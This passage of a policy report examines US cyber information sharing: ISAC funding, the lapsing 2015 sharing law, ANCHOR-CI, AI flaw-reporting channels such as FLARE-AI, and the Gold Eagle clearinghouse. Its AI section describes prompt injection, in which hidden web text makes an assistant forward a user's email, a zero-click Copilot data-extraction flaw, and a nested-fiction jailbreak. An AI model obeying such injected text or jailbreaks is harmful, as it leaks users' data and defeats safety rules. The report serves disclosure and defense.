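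An ISAC that loses members can't cut its costs in proportion, because a warning costs about as much to write for 10,000 readers as for 20,000. Suppose an ISAC costs $20 million a year and splits that equally among 20,000 members, who each pay $1,000. If half of them decline to pay, the fee for the rest rises to $2,000, and more of them may leave. Members that leave also stop sharing their findings, and a town that can't afford the fee stops receiving warnings. The ISAC would lose fewer small towns if its fees rose with a member's budget.

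The MS-ISAC stayed open after the change. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI in which state and local bodies of different sizes will use AI to find, check and rank their security problems. That could help a utility with no security staff decide what to fix. But the pilot reaches only its participants, while the federal money had paid for warnings to every member.

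### CISA's staff

CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he noted that CISA had been sending fewer alerts and attributed this to cuts in federal staff and money. The White House has asked for deeper cuts.

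These losses affect more than alerts, because CISA also pays for CVE, keeps the catalog of exploited flaws, adds data to CVE records, runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) and is writing the rule on mandatory incident reports. One bad budget could weaken all of these seemingly separate safeguards in the same year.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

A company that wants to share a finding also has to consider the legal risk. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives an early example. In May 2000 a financial-industry information-sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but it didn't directly alert the relevant agencies. CNAS attributes this to legal fears but gives no evidence that they were the reason.

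The 2015 sharing law is meant to remove that fear. It covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and defines indicators more broadly than security analysts do. The definition in the U.S. Code (2020) includes information necessary to describe or identify suspicious probing of a network, a method of exploiting a flaw, or "a security vulnerability". An attacker's address and the flaw in Tarn could therefore both qualify as indicators.

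The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) describe the main protections:

- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing or receiving the information in the way the law allows.
- **Antitrust claims.** Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law. (This doesn't let them discuss prices.)
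- **Public disclosure.** Federal and state public-records laws don't apply to what a company shares under the act.
- **Regulatory use.** The law limits how far the government can use the information in enforcement against companies.

A company that shares information also keeps any legal privilege it had over it, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. To qualify, it must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information. Privacy was the main worry when Congress debated the bill, but the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no unlawful sharing of personal information.

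GAO concluded in July 2025 that work under the law had "positively contributed" to sharing. Its evidence was mostly that agencies had written the required policies and built the required tools. GAO didn't compare the volume of sharing with what it would have been without legal protection.

### Limits of the protection

The law protects a company from being sued for sharing information, but not for the break-in itself. If the water utility leaves its PumpView console unpatched and customers' data leaks, the customers can still sue. CNAS also points out that the strongest protection applies to information sent through designated DHS channels, so a utility that sends an attacker's address elsewhere in the government may have less protection.

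According to WilmerHale, the 2015 law protects companies from liability for monitoring their networks but not for operating defensive measures. The Congressional Research Service's summary suggests that the law covers protective action too, but WilmerHale cites the specific section. If the utility acts on a warning by blocking an address that turns out to belong to a customer's legitimate service, the law won't protect it from a claim.

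How far the law covers a newly found flaw that nobody has attacked is less clear. The best argument for coverage is that the law's definition lists vulnerabilities separately from attacks. The government's guidance also gives the example of a software publisher reporting a flaw it found in its own software. But the definition covers only information "necessary to describe or identify" the flaw. Tarn's name, the affected versions and a short explanation should qualify, though a complete attack program or a large piece of a customer's private code might not. The law also protects the sharing and not the method of discovery, so a researcher who broke into somebody's server to find the flaw could still face legal action.

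CNAS argues that companies also don't know which AI-related problems the law covers, and notes that DHS guidance from November 2025 doesn't mention AI. The law's definition includes tricking a user who has legitimate access to a system, for example, but it isn't obvious that an AI assistant is a "user".

Distillation, in which someone queries a model many times and trains a competing model on the answers, is another hard case. The law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and a company accused of distillation could argue that this is all it did. Daniel told Roll Call that the current definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation and similar attacks.

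The Congressional Research Service adds that the definitions don't explicitly cover operational technology, meaning computers, such as PumpView, that control physical equipment. However, the definitions do seem to cover PumpView, because the law counts industrial control systems as information systems.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress set the law to expire after ten years and has since extended it for short periods, mostly in bills that fund the government. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of the law's two lapses from CISA's guidance.

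| Period | Status of the law |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under the second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under the third extension |

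The third extension came in a September funding bill, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The February extension applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. That may help a company sued over information it shared during a gap. But it couldn't have reassured anyone in October 2025, because nobody could know then what Congress would pass in February.

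Sharing remains legal during a lapse. A former senior CISA official told MeriTalk during the first lapse that earlier submissions would stay protected, but that anyone with a new indicator would have to discuss the risk with their lawyers before sharing it. Even a few days' delay could make an indicator worthless.

### Whether sharing fell

Most warnings about a lapse were predictions. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, thought sharing might be "chilled". CNAS cited a congressional staffer's estimate that the flow of threat information would fall by "maybe" 80% to 90%. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the market for cybersecurity services could collapse without the law's explicit permissions.

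The few effects reported since then are much milder. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding. He has no obvious reason to play down the problem, since he leads a sharing organization, wants Congress to renew the law, and co-wrote the CNAS article, which had predicted a sharp decline if the legal protection disappeared.

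That is one person's impression, and the Cyber Threat Alliance's members are security companies that share as part of their business. They may already have contracts that settle liability. A hospital or a small utility could easily have reacted differently. Daniel was also speaking while an extension was in force, so his remark is weak evidence about the two gaps.

Better data might not settle the question. CISA kept AIS running through the first lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025), but the lapse coincided with a government shutdown, for which CISA had planned to keep only 889 of about 2,540 employees at work. Any fall in AIS traffic could have come from the missing staff or from the loss of a single big contributor. In 2022, while the law was in force, one such loss cut the volume by about as much as the staffer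 predicted.

There is no good evidence on whether sharing fell during either lapse. The damage from repeated short extensions may be easier to see in companies' plans than in how much they share. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, advised companies to prepare for a further lapse and reconsider how they share. A company that needs a year to build an automated connection has to decide whether to start, knowing the legal protection may end in a few weeks.

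### The dispute in the Senate

Few people in Congress oppose the law itself. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it to 2035 with some changes, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it for the same period. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a simple extension.

Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mainly to CISA's past work on disinformation. The Biden administration denied that this work had limited free speech and said it had ended. Peters accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

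Supporters are now trying to bypass the committee through the annual defense bill. The House version would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House text, arguing that defenders need legal certainty because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The negotiators hadn't decided as of a November 23 report in Bureaucracy Times. Without another extension, the law expires on December 11.

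Renewing the present text for ten years would end the repeated deadlines but could leave the uncertainty about AI in place for a decade. Daniel prefers a medium-length renewal that gives Congress time to rewrite the definitions. That seems sensible if Congress does rewrite them. Otherwise the Senate will have the same argument again in a few years.

### ANCHOR-CI

Infrastructure companies also need a forum for talking to the government as a group. From 2006 they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS ended in March 2025. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, the decision surprised many operators and left them without threat information and support they relied on.

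On July 1, 2026, DHS published a notice creating a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for individual sectors, industries, regions and problems that cross sectors. The notice describes forums where officials and companies can review current threats, discuss "potential vulnerabilities" and form recommendations. These recommendations go to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026).

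CISA has more control over ANCHOR-CI than it had over CIPAC, whose sector councils mostly organized themselves. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* reports that CISA must approve the councils, their leaders and their members, and that the notice leaves out many of the rules on ethics, meetings and records that CIPAC's charter contained. Its author, Kelly Rae Murray, runs a group that wants a role in such councils, but the concern is reasonable because companies may speak less freely if CISA chooses the members. CISA also now has fewer people to manage the membership.

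The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires government advisory bodies to meet in public. CIPAC was also exempt, although CyberScoop calls the exemption a key difference between the two. DHS (2006) justified CIPAC's exemption by quoting advisers who feared that the country's enemies would learn from public discussion how best to attack infrastructure.

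Closed meetings don't protect members from lawsuits. If three console makers discuss a shared flaw at an ANCHOR-CI meeting, the exemption keeps the public out, but a customer could still sue over what they shared, and a competitor could still allege collusion. A DHS notice can't grant immunity from such claims. The companies would depend on the 2015 law, which protects only information that fits its definitions. A general conversation about which plants are badly defended might not fit them.

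A 2002 law with no expiry date would still protect some of what they tell the government. It lets companies submit "critical infrastructure information" to DHS in confidence. The U.S. Code (2024) defines this to include assessments of a facility's vulnerability, so it could cover a utility's own report on its pumps. The law keeps such reports out of public-records releases and restricts their use in civil lawsuits, but it gives competitors no antitrust protection when they talk to each other. If Congress lets the 2015 law lapse on December 11, ANCHOR-CI's members could still meet, but their lawyers would have good reason to limit what members share. Banks have raised similar legal worries about Gold Eagle.

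## Reporting flaws in AI systems

Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an AI assistant forward a water utility employee's email to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Whoever discovers the attack can report it, but for several reasons the finding is harder to handle than the flaw in Tarn, the image library inside the utility's PumpView console.

### How flaws in AI systems differ

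Tarn crashes every time it opens the researcher's test file, but the hidden text may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If the text works 5% of the time, an analyst who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and may reject a real flaw. The analyst would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Confirming a fix also takes many attempts. 59 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below 5%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

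The assistant also runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can change the model without telling anyone or giving it a new version number. The attack may stop working before an analyst gets to the report, and the analyst can't install last week's model to check. But a fix to a hosted assistant reaches every user at once, whereas the utility has to wait until the pumps are idle to install a fix for PumpView.

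The same hidden text may work on assistants from several developers. Each developer has trained its own model and has to work out its own defense, whereas the many products affected by Tarn's flaw all contain the same code and can use the same patch. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same weakness. Unless somebody else passes the report on, the researcher has to contact every developer separately.

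Tarn's volunteers can remove their flaw by adding the missing size check, but the assistant's flaw may never have a complete patch. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish which parts to obey. A developer can train it to ignore this particular sentence, but a reworded one may still work. Vultron, CERT/CC's model of a disclosure case, treats a fix as either ready or not ready, whereas a fix for the assistant might only reduce the attack's success rate to one in 500.

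It may be better to change the product than the model. If an assistant can't send email without the user's approval, an attacker's hidden text does much less harm, however it is worded. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that people who test AI concentrate on models and neglect the systems around them. A report that names only the model could likewise lead the developer to look for a fix in the wrong place.

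Finally, a flaw report may itself be dangerous. Tarn's test file only crashes a program, and turning it into an attack takes skill. But the report on the assistant contains the hidden sentence, which anyone can paste into a web page. For other flaws, the evidence is the model's harmful output. The hardest case is an image model that produces child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Few of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared give any guidance on this.

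### How the CVE rules apply

The CVE Program's 2024 rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) define a vulnerability broadly enough to include anything that lets someone violate a product's security policy, even an unwritten one. A CNA isn't supposed to refuse an identifier only because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The email attack exposes private information, so it should qualify.

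There is a close precedent. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an employee a specially written email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. (Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE records related to machine learning, but they cite pages from 2020 and 2023, so the count is out of date.)

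Most of the differences described above don't stop a CNA from issuing an identifier. The definition doesn't require an attack to work every time. A CNA can tag a record as covering a service that runs only on the vendor's computers, publish it before a fix exists, and leave the hidden sentence out of the description. Attacks that transfer between developers are more awkward to record, because CNAs normally give separate identifiers to products that don't share code. An attack that works on five assistants would probably need five records, and somebody would have to link them.

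An identifier is also less useful for a flaw in a hosted assistant than for one in PumpView, because the utility's scanner compares CVE records with a list of installed software, and a hosted assistant isn't on that list. The record mainly gives people a common name for the flaw.

Many other problems with AI systems don't qualify as vulnerabilities. Dangerous medical advice from a model, for example, doesn't violate any security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw almost as the CVE rules define a vulnerability, but they extend the definition to policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Several organizations have built separate channels for reporting this wider group of flaws.

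### The channels so far

The table shows what four of these channels collect, according to Longpre and colleagues' comparison.

| Channel | Accepts | Fields (compulsory) | Coordinates with other organizations | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 19 (7) | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 (6) | No | Yes |
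| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Incidents | 53 (15) | Yes | No |
| CISA's incident form | Security incidents | 28–45 (18–20) | Yes | No |

The AI Incident Database mostly gathers cases that have already appeared in the news. It had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025, but that number depends on what journalists cover as well as on how often AI systems fail. The email attack might appear there after it had harmed someone and been reported, which would help researchers but come too late for the first victims. The AI Vulnerability Database takes cases from users and sorts them by whether they concern security, ethics or performance. It could list the attack before anyone was harmed, though a developer would still have to notice the entry.

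MITRE's incident-sharing system, which opened in October 2024, concentrates on attacks against AI systems, and its form is the most detailed in the comparison. Neither MITRE's form nor CISA's leads to publication, so outsiders can't easily tell how many reports either organization receives or how it handles them.

Only the developers can fix an AI assistant, and their reporting forms are hard to navigate. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability reward program, and sends reports about harmful content elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some people post the attack on social media instead.

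The forms also fail to collect details that developers need. A user can reach Anthropic's Claude through its website, a programming interface or another company's product, and in several versions and modes. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which of these the reporter used, but most forms collect only the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google's reward program ask about the reporter's plans to publish, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

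The most direct answer to flaws that affect several developers is an agreement the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025. Its members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If they apply it fully, a report of the email attack to one member would reach all of them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still finds gaps in who participates, how much the forum deals with security, and how organized the sharing is. Developers outside the forum and the many companies that build products on members' models would also have to hear about the attack some other way.

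CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, takes a broader approach. It explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA says about 150 specialists helped shape the playbook through two exercises with simulated incidents. The exercises probably made the instructions clearer, but they can't show whether companies will share information about a real incident that could embarrass them. CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but it has since lost many of its staff.

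### CERT/CC's experience

Two of CERT/CC's published cases show how much AI-related flaws can differ. In January 2024, CERT/CC described a flaw in graphics processors from several makers that let one program read data another had left in memory, including an AI model's responses to somebody else. The flaw was in ordinary hardware and software, so CERT/CC could handle it much like Tarn's, with an identifier and updates from the makers.

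In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The jailbreaks worked on assistants from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario, and then a second scenario inside it where the rules didn't apply. Users had no update to install, and each company had to adjust its own service.

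The ordinary procedure seems to work well when the fault is in the hardware or code around a model. When the fault is in the model's behavior, CERT/CC can't offer a definitive fix, but it can still contact all the affected companies, which is the hardest part for a lone researcher. Longpre and colleagues cite CERT/CC's 2024 account of its AI cases as a sign that coordinators have begun to handle such flaws in their existing work. They found that AI researchers are much less likely than software security experts to know that CERT/CC exists.

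### Proposals for outside researchers

Researchers had proposed disclosure rules for AI before anyone built a common reporting form. Organizers tested one version of these rules at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Participants received a document stating what a model was for and which problems were in scope. They had to submit statistically valid reports instead of a single bad answer. Such reports take much more work than a screenshot, but they account for behavior that varies between runs. An independent panel settled disputes, so the developer could not decide alone whether a flaw counted.

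In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed three changes: standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a shared system for getting each report to every affected company. They also called for legal protection for researchers. Several of them had asked AI companies in 2024 for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test their systems in good faith.

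The person who discovers the email attack could have her account suspended. She has to try the hidden text many times to measure how often it works, and this may look just like an attack to the developer. The 2015 sharing law doesn't cover her testing, and US copyright rules contain only limited exemptions for security research.

An attacker could also claim to be a researcher, so it makes sense for a company to attach conditions to its promise of protection, such as testing only on one's own accounts and reporting promptly. The promise can't stop another company from suing or make illegal material legal to possess.

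### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues described in June 2026, is a free, open-source form that lets a researcher write one report and send it to many organizations. Its designers consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total.

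It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers sort the report into one of four types. If the hidden text has not yet exposed anyone's email, the answers are no and yes, and the researcher gets the vulnerability form. If the utility's email has already gone to the stranger, she gets the security incident form. The other two types are for flaws that involve no attacker, one for harm that has happened and the other for harm that could happen.

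The compulsory fields cover who is reporting, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time, though reports can be anonymous. The optional fields address several of the difficulties with AI flaws. The researcher can add steps to reproduce the attack, its success rate, and a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs even if the model has since changed. She can also say whether she has published the attack. Because these fields are optional, some reports will lack the most important details.

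If she answers yes to the third question, the form stops and directs her to the proper authorities. Child-safety specialists had suggested also letting people send a separate report without the illegal material. Blocking the report is legally safer, but the developer won't learn of the flaw through FLARE-AI.

Otherwise the form produces a file that both people and software can read. The researcher can download it and handle the reporting herself, or pick recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The form suggests the developer of any model she names, coordinators such as CERT/CC if she reports a security flaw, and the incident databases if harm has already happened. FLARE-AI then sends the report by email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system.

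FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy of the reports, so it doesn't create another store of unpatched flaws for attackers to target. But the recipients keep copies, and any of them could leak the email attack. The form makes it easy to choose 20 recipients when five would be enough.

The design also makes worthless reports easier to send, and it includes no one to check them first. If rejecting a report takes an hour, sending it to 20 organizations wastes 20 hours. Structured fields can still be wrong. In the paper's sample report, the system field names OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description mostly concerns parts of two other models, ada and babbage. All three are OpenAI's, so the report would still reach the right company, but confusing two developers' models could send a report to the wrong one.

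The evidence so far concerns whether people can use the form. Security researchers tested early prototypes on real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed the problems they encountered, which were unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option. Several organizations have committed to connecting their systems. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination, and those results will matter more than the design.

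### The dispute over an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI center and the National Cyber Director's office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. CNAS (2026) writes that the plan also promised companies guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities, and that the administration's approach relies heavily on the 2015 information-sharing law.

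Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that agencies were still circulating a draft memo with "a couple of different options" and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that he wanted to avoid copying what private groups already did and to get the design right so that AI companies wouldn't feel the need to create a parallel group later. The companies arguably already had such a group in the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement was almost a year old.

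IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, opposes a new center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing ISACs discuss AI threats and adapt their warnings to each industry. The government can already send them any information it has about such threats.

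IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is persuasive for attacks that criminals carry out with AI. The water utility needs to know that someone is breaking into PumpView, and it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the attack. WaterISAC already reaches the utility, which probably wouldn't join a separate center for AI.

The argument is weaker for flaws in AI systems themselves, which IT-ISAC hardly discusses. Gekker and colleagues argue for a dedicated body on the grounds that existing channels weren't designed to pass AI-specific incidents between competing developers while protecting their secrets, that a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, and that a finding may be out of date within months. They also describe ISACs as proven in finance, energy and healthcare, but there is too little public evidence on what ISAC members contribute to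 support that claim.

One practical advantage of a dedicated group is that free riding is harder among a handful of developers who deal with each other constantly. But the group would still need the existing ISACs to reach everyone else. Developers could work out how to block the hidden text, while WaterISAC tells utilities to turn off the assistant's permission to send email. The group could be part of IT-ISAC or an extension of the Frontier Model Forum, so it doesn't obviously require a new federal center.

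### The survey of priorities

Gekker and colleagues also asked experts to rank what AI security needs most. They began with five interviews, out of 30 people invited, and a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and nonprofits added to the list at a workshop and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort involved, and two researchers counted existing efforts. The formula for cost-effectiveness was:

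average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

"Information and incident sharing" ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The category merges three projects that scored quite differently, so its ranks are not clear evidence of strong support for an AI-ISAC.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government sharing intelligence with AI developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
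| Organizations for sharing information, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

Government intelligence came second. The AI-ISAC project came seventh for importance and was about a seventh as cost-effective as writing protocols. The survey therefore supports agreeing on how to report incidents more strongly than it supports building a new organization.

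The rankings are also fragile. Before averaging the scores, Gekker and colleagues converted the 1 to 5 scale into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the gap between a 4 and a 5 became 90 points. If all 14 participants scored the AI-ISAC project and one had given it a 5 instead of a 4, its average would have risen by 6.4 points, enough to move it from seventh place to fourth. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion can amplify extreme ratings and that they recruited participants largely through professional networks. Some of the researchers also disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. These ties matter more for their recommendations on testing and auditing than for those on information sharing.

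### The White House task force

The White House has since started work on another channel. Its Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the force's leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification", but new laws or rules didn't come up at the meeting. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

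In November, the White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). CISA already works with these organizations, but the task force's public discussions have left it out. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. If the reporting channel is under intelligence officials, classification could also keep its warnings from utilities, as it does with other warnings.

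In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Developers would then qualify for free federal services, including threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects agencies to fight over who leads.

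The person who found the hidden text can currently choose from several reporting forms, but no single organization is responsible for getting the report to every affected developer. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, would suit the flaw in Tarn much better than the attack on the assistant.

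## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse has four tasks:

- coordinate scanning, so that organizations don't all search the same software
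- discover flaws and check that they are real
- decide which fixes come first
- coordinate the distribution of patches

Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The order doesn't let Treasury force a company to submit a flaw, a maintainer to fix it or a utility to install the fix, and it provides no new money.

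### The July launch and the August release

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. Its statement claimed that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but didn't name the companies involved. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, an official told reporters that commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would search for flaws. A month earlier, the administration had made Anthropic take Mythos offline over security worries, but relaxed the order a few weeks later. Anthropic has said it will participate.

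According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the White House launched Gold Eagle without explaining how the initiative would choose software to test, how long findings would stay among participants, or whether anyone had to promise to write or install patches.

CISA's August 14 fact sheet describes Gold Eagle as software that takes in AI-assisted reports, validates them and removes duplicates. That is only part of the work set out in the order. The table compares the order's four tasks with what officials had described by the end of August.

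| Task | Public description |
|---|---|
| Coordinate scanning | A goal, with no method for assigning software to participants |
| Find and validate flaws | AI models search, and Gold Eagle screens incoming reports |
| Prioritize fixes | A team of government and industry engineers, of unknown size |
| Distribute patches | A secure system for sharing flaws, still under construction in July |

### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

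Suppose a security company's AI model finds the flaw in Tarn, the image library, along with 200 flaws in other software. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, and the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) both summarize CISA's account of what happens next:

1. The company sends its reports to Gold Eagle. Anyone with an ordinary report should keep using VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform for coordinating cases.
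2. Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates.
3. Each report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE.
4. Analysts use VINCE to work with the affected vendors, as they did before Gold Eagle existed.
5. Software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators receive the validated information.

These accounts omit two important details: what form a report must take and how Gold Eagle recognizes duplicates. It is also unclear who may submit directly to Gold Eagle, though Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that anyone could submit flaws to the program through VINCE.

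Other accounts order the steps differently. The law firm Steptoe says reports go to VINCE first and then to Gold Eagle. A spokesman for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the Carnegie Mellon center that includes CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE itself would take in the reports and use AI to prioritize them for CERT/CC's analysts. CISA's version is probably the most reliable because CISA helps run the program. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) also describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that passes selected reports to VINCE.

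The press has used different names for the platform too. CyberScoop and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* call it "VINTS", but both give its full name as the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which fits "VINCE", the name in CISA's release. Officials introduced the platform on a press call, and the two names sound almost the same, so the reporters probably misheard.

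CISA has since planned a separate platform, VINCE-NT. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, CISA would open it on September 17 and require it for all reports to CISA after November 17. People can still use the older VINCE to contact CERT/CC, but CISA will manage its own cases in VINCE-NT. If CISA kept to that schedule, Gold Eagle's cases presumably now open in VINCE-NT, and a finder who uses VINCE can't count on CISA to act.

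### No published results

The government doesn't appear to have published any figures for reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, by the disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris, recommended measuring how many flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often bugs return, both before and after a program starts. Without figures from before July, Treasury would have trouble showing that Gold Eagle had sped anything up.

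### The case for less duplicate scanning

The best argument for Gold Eagle is that many organizations are using similar models to scan the same popular software. Suppose five companies each scan a library that contains 100 flaws, and each scan independently finds 60 of them. Together they find about 99, but the maintainers receive 300 reports, roughly 200 of them duplicates. If each company had instead scanned a different library with 100 flaws, they would have found 300 flaws in total, and each library's maintainers would have received 60 reports. The advantage of dividing the work is even larger if the models tend to find the same bugs, because repeated scans then add less.

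Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt similarly argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that duplicate scanning takes up time that analysts could spend fixing flaws. But it still makes sense to scan the most important software several times, because in the example a single scan leaves 40 flaws in each library for an attacker to find.

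Moussouris points out that Gold Eagle can only coordinate its own participants. If two of the five companies join, the other three will still scan whatever they like. She expects the most realistic gain to come from federal agencies coordinating their own scans. That would save money but wouldn't help volunteers like Tarn's much, because they receive reports from all over the world.

Gold Eagle may help more by removing duplicates that have already arrived and getting fixes to everyone affected. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be "real value if it is executed well". Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared information could be especially valuable to small operators that can't find flaws themselves. The water utility is one such operator, but it would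 benefit only if someone told it that its PumpView console contains Tarn.

### Who controls the program

Treasury houses Gold Eagle, CISA helps run it, the Defense Department supports it, and SEI built the system that receives reports. Outsiders can't easily tell which of them makes the daily decisions, or who would decide if CERT/CC wanted to give Tarn's volunteers another month but Treasury wanted to warn banks now.

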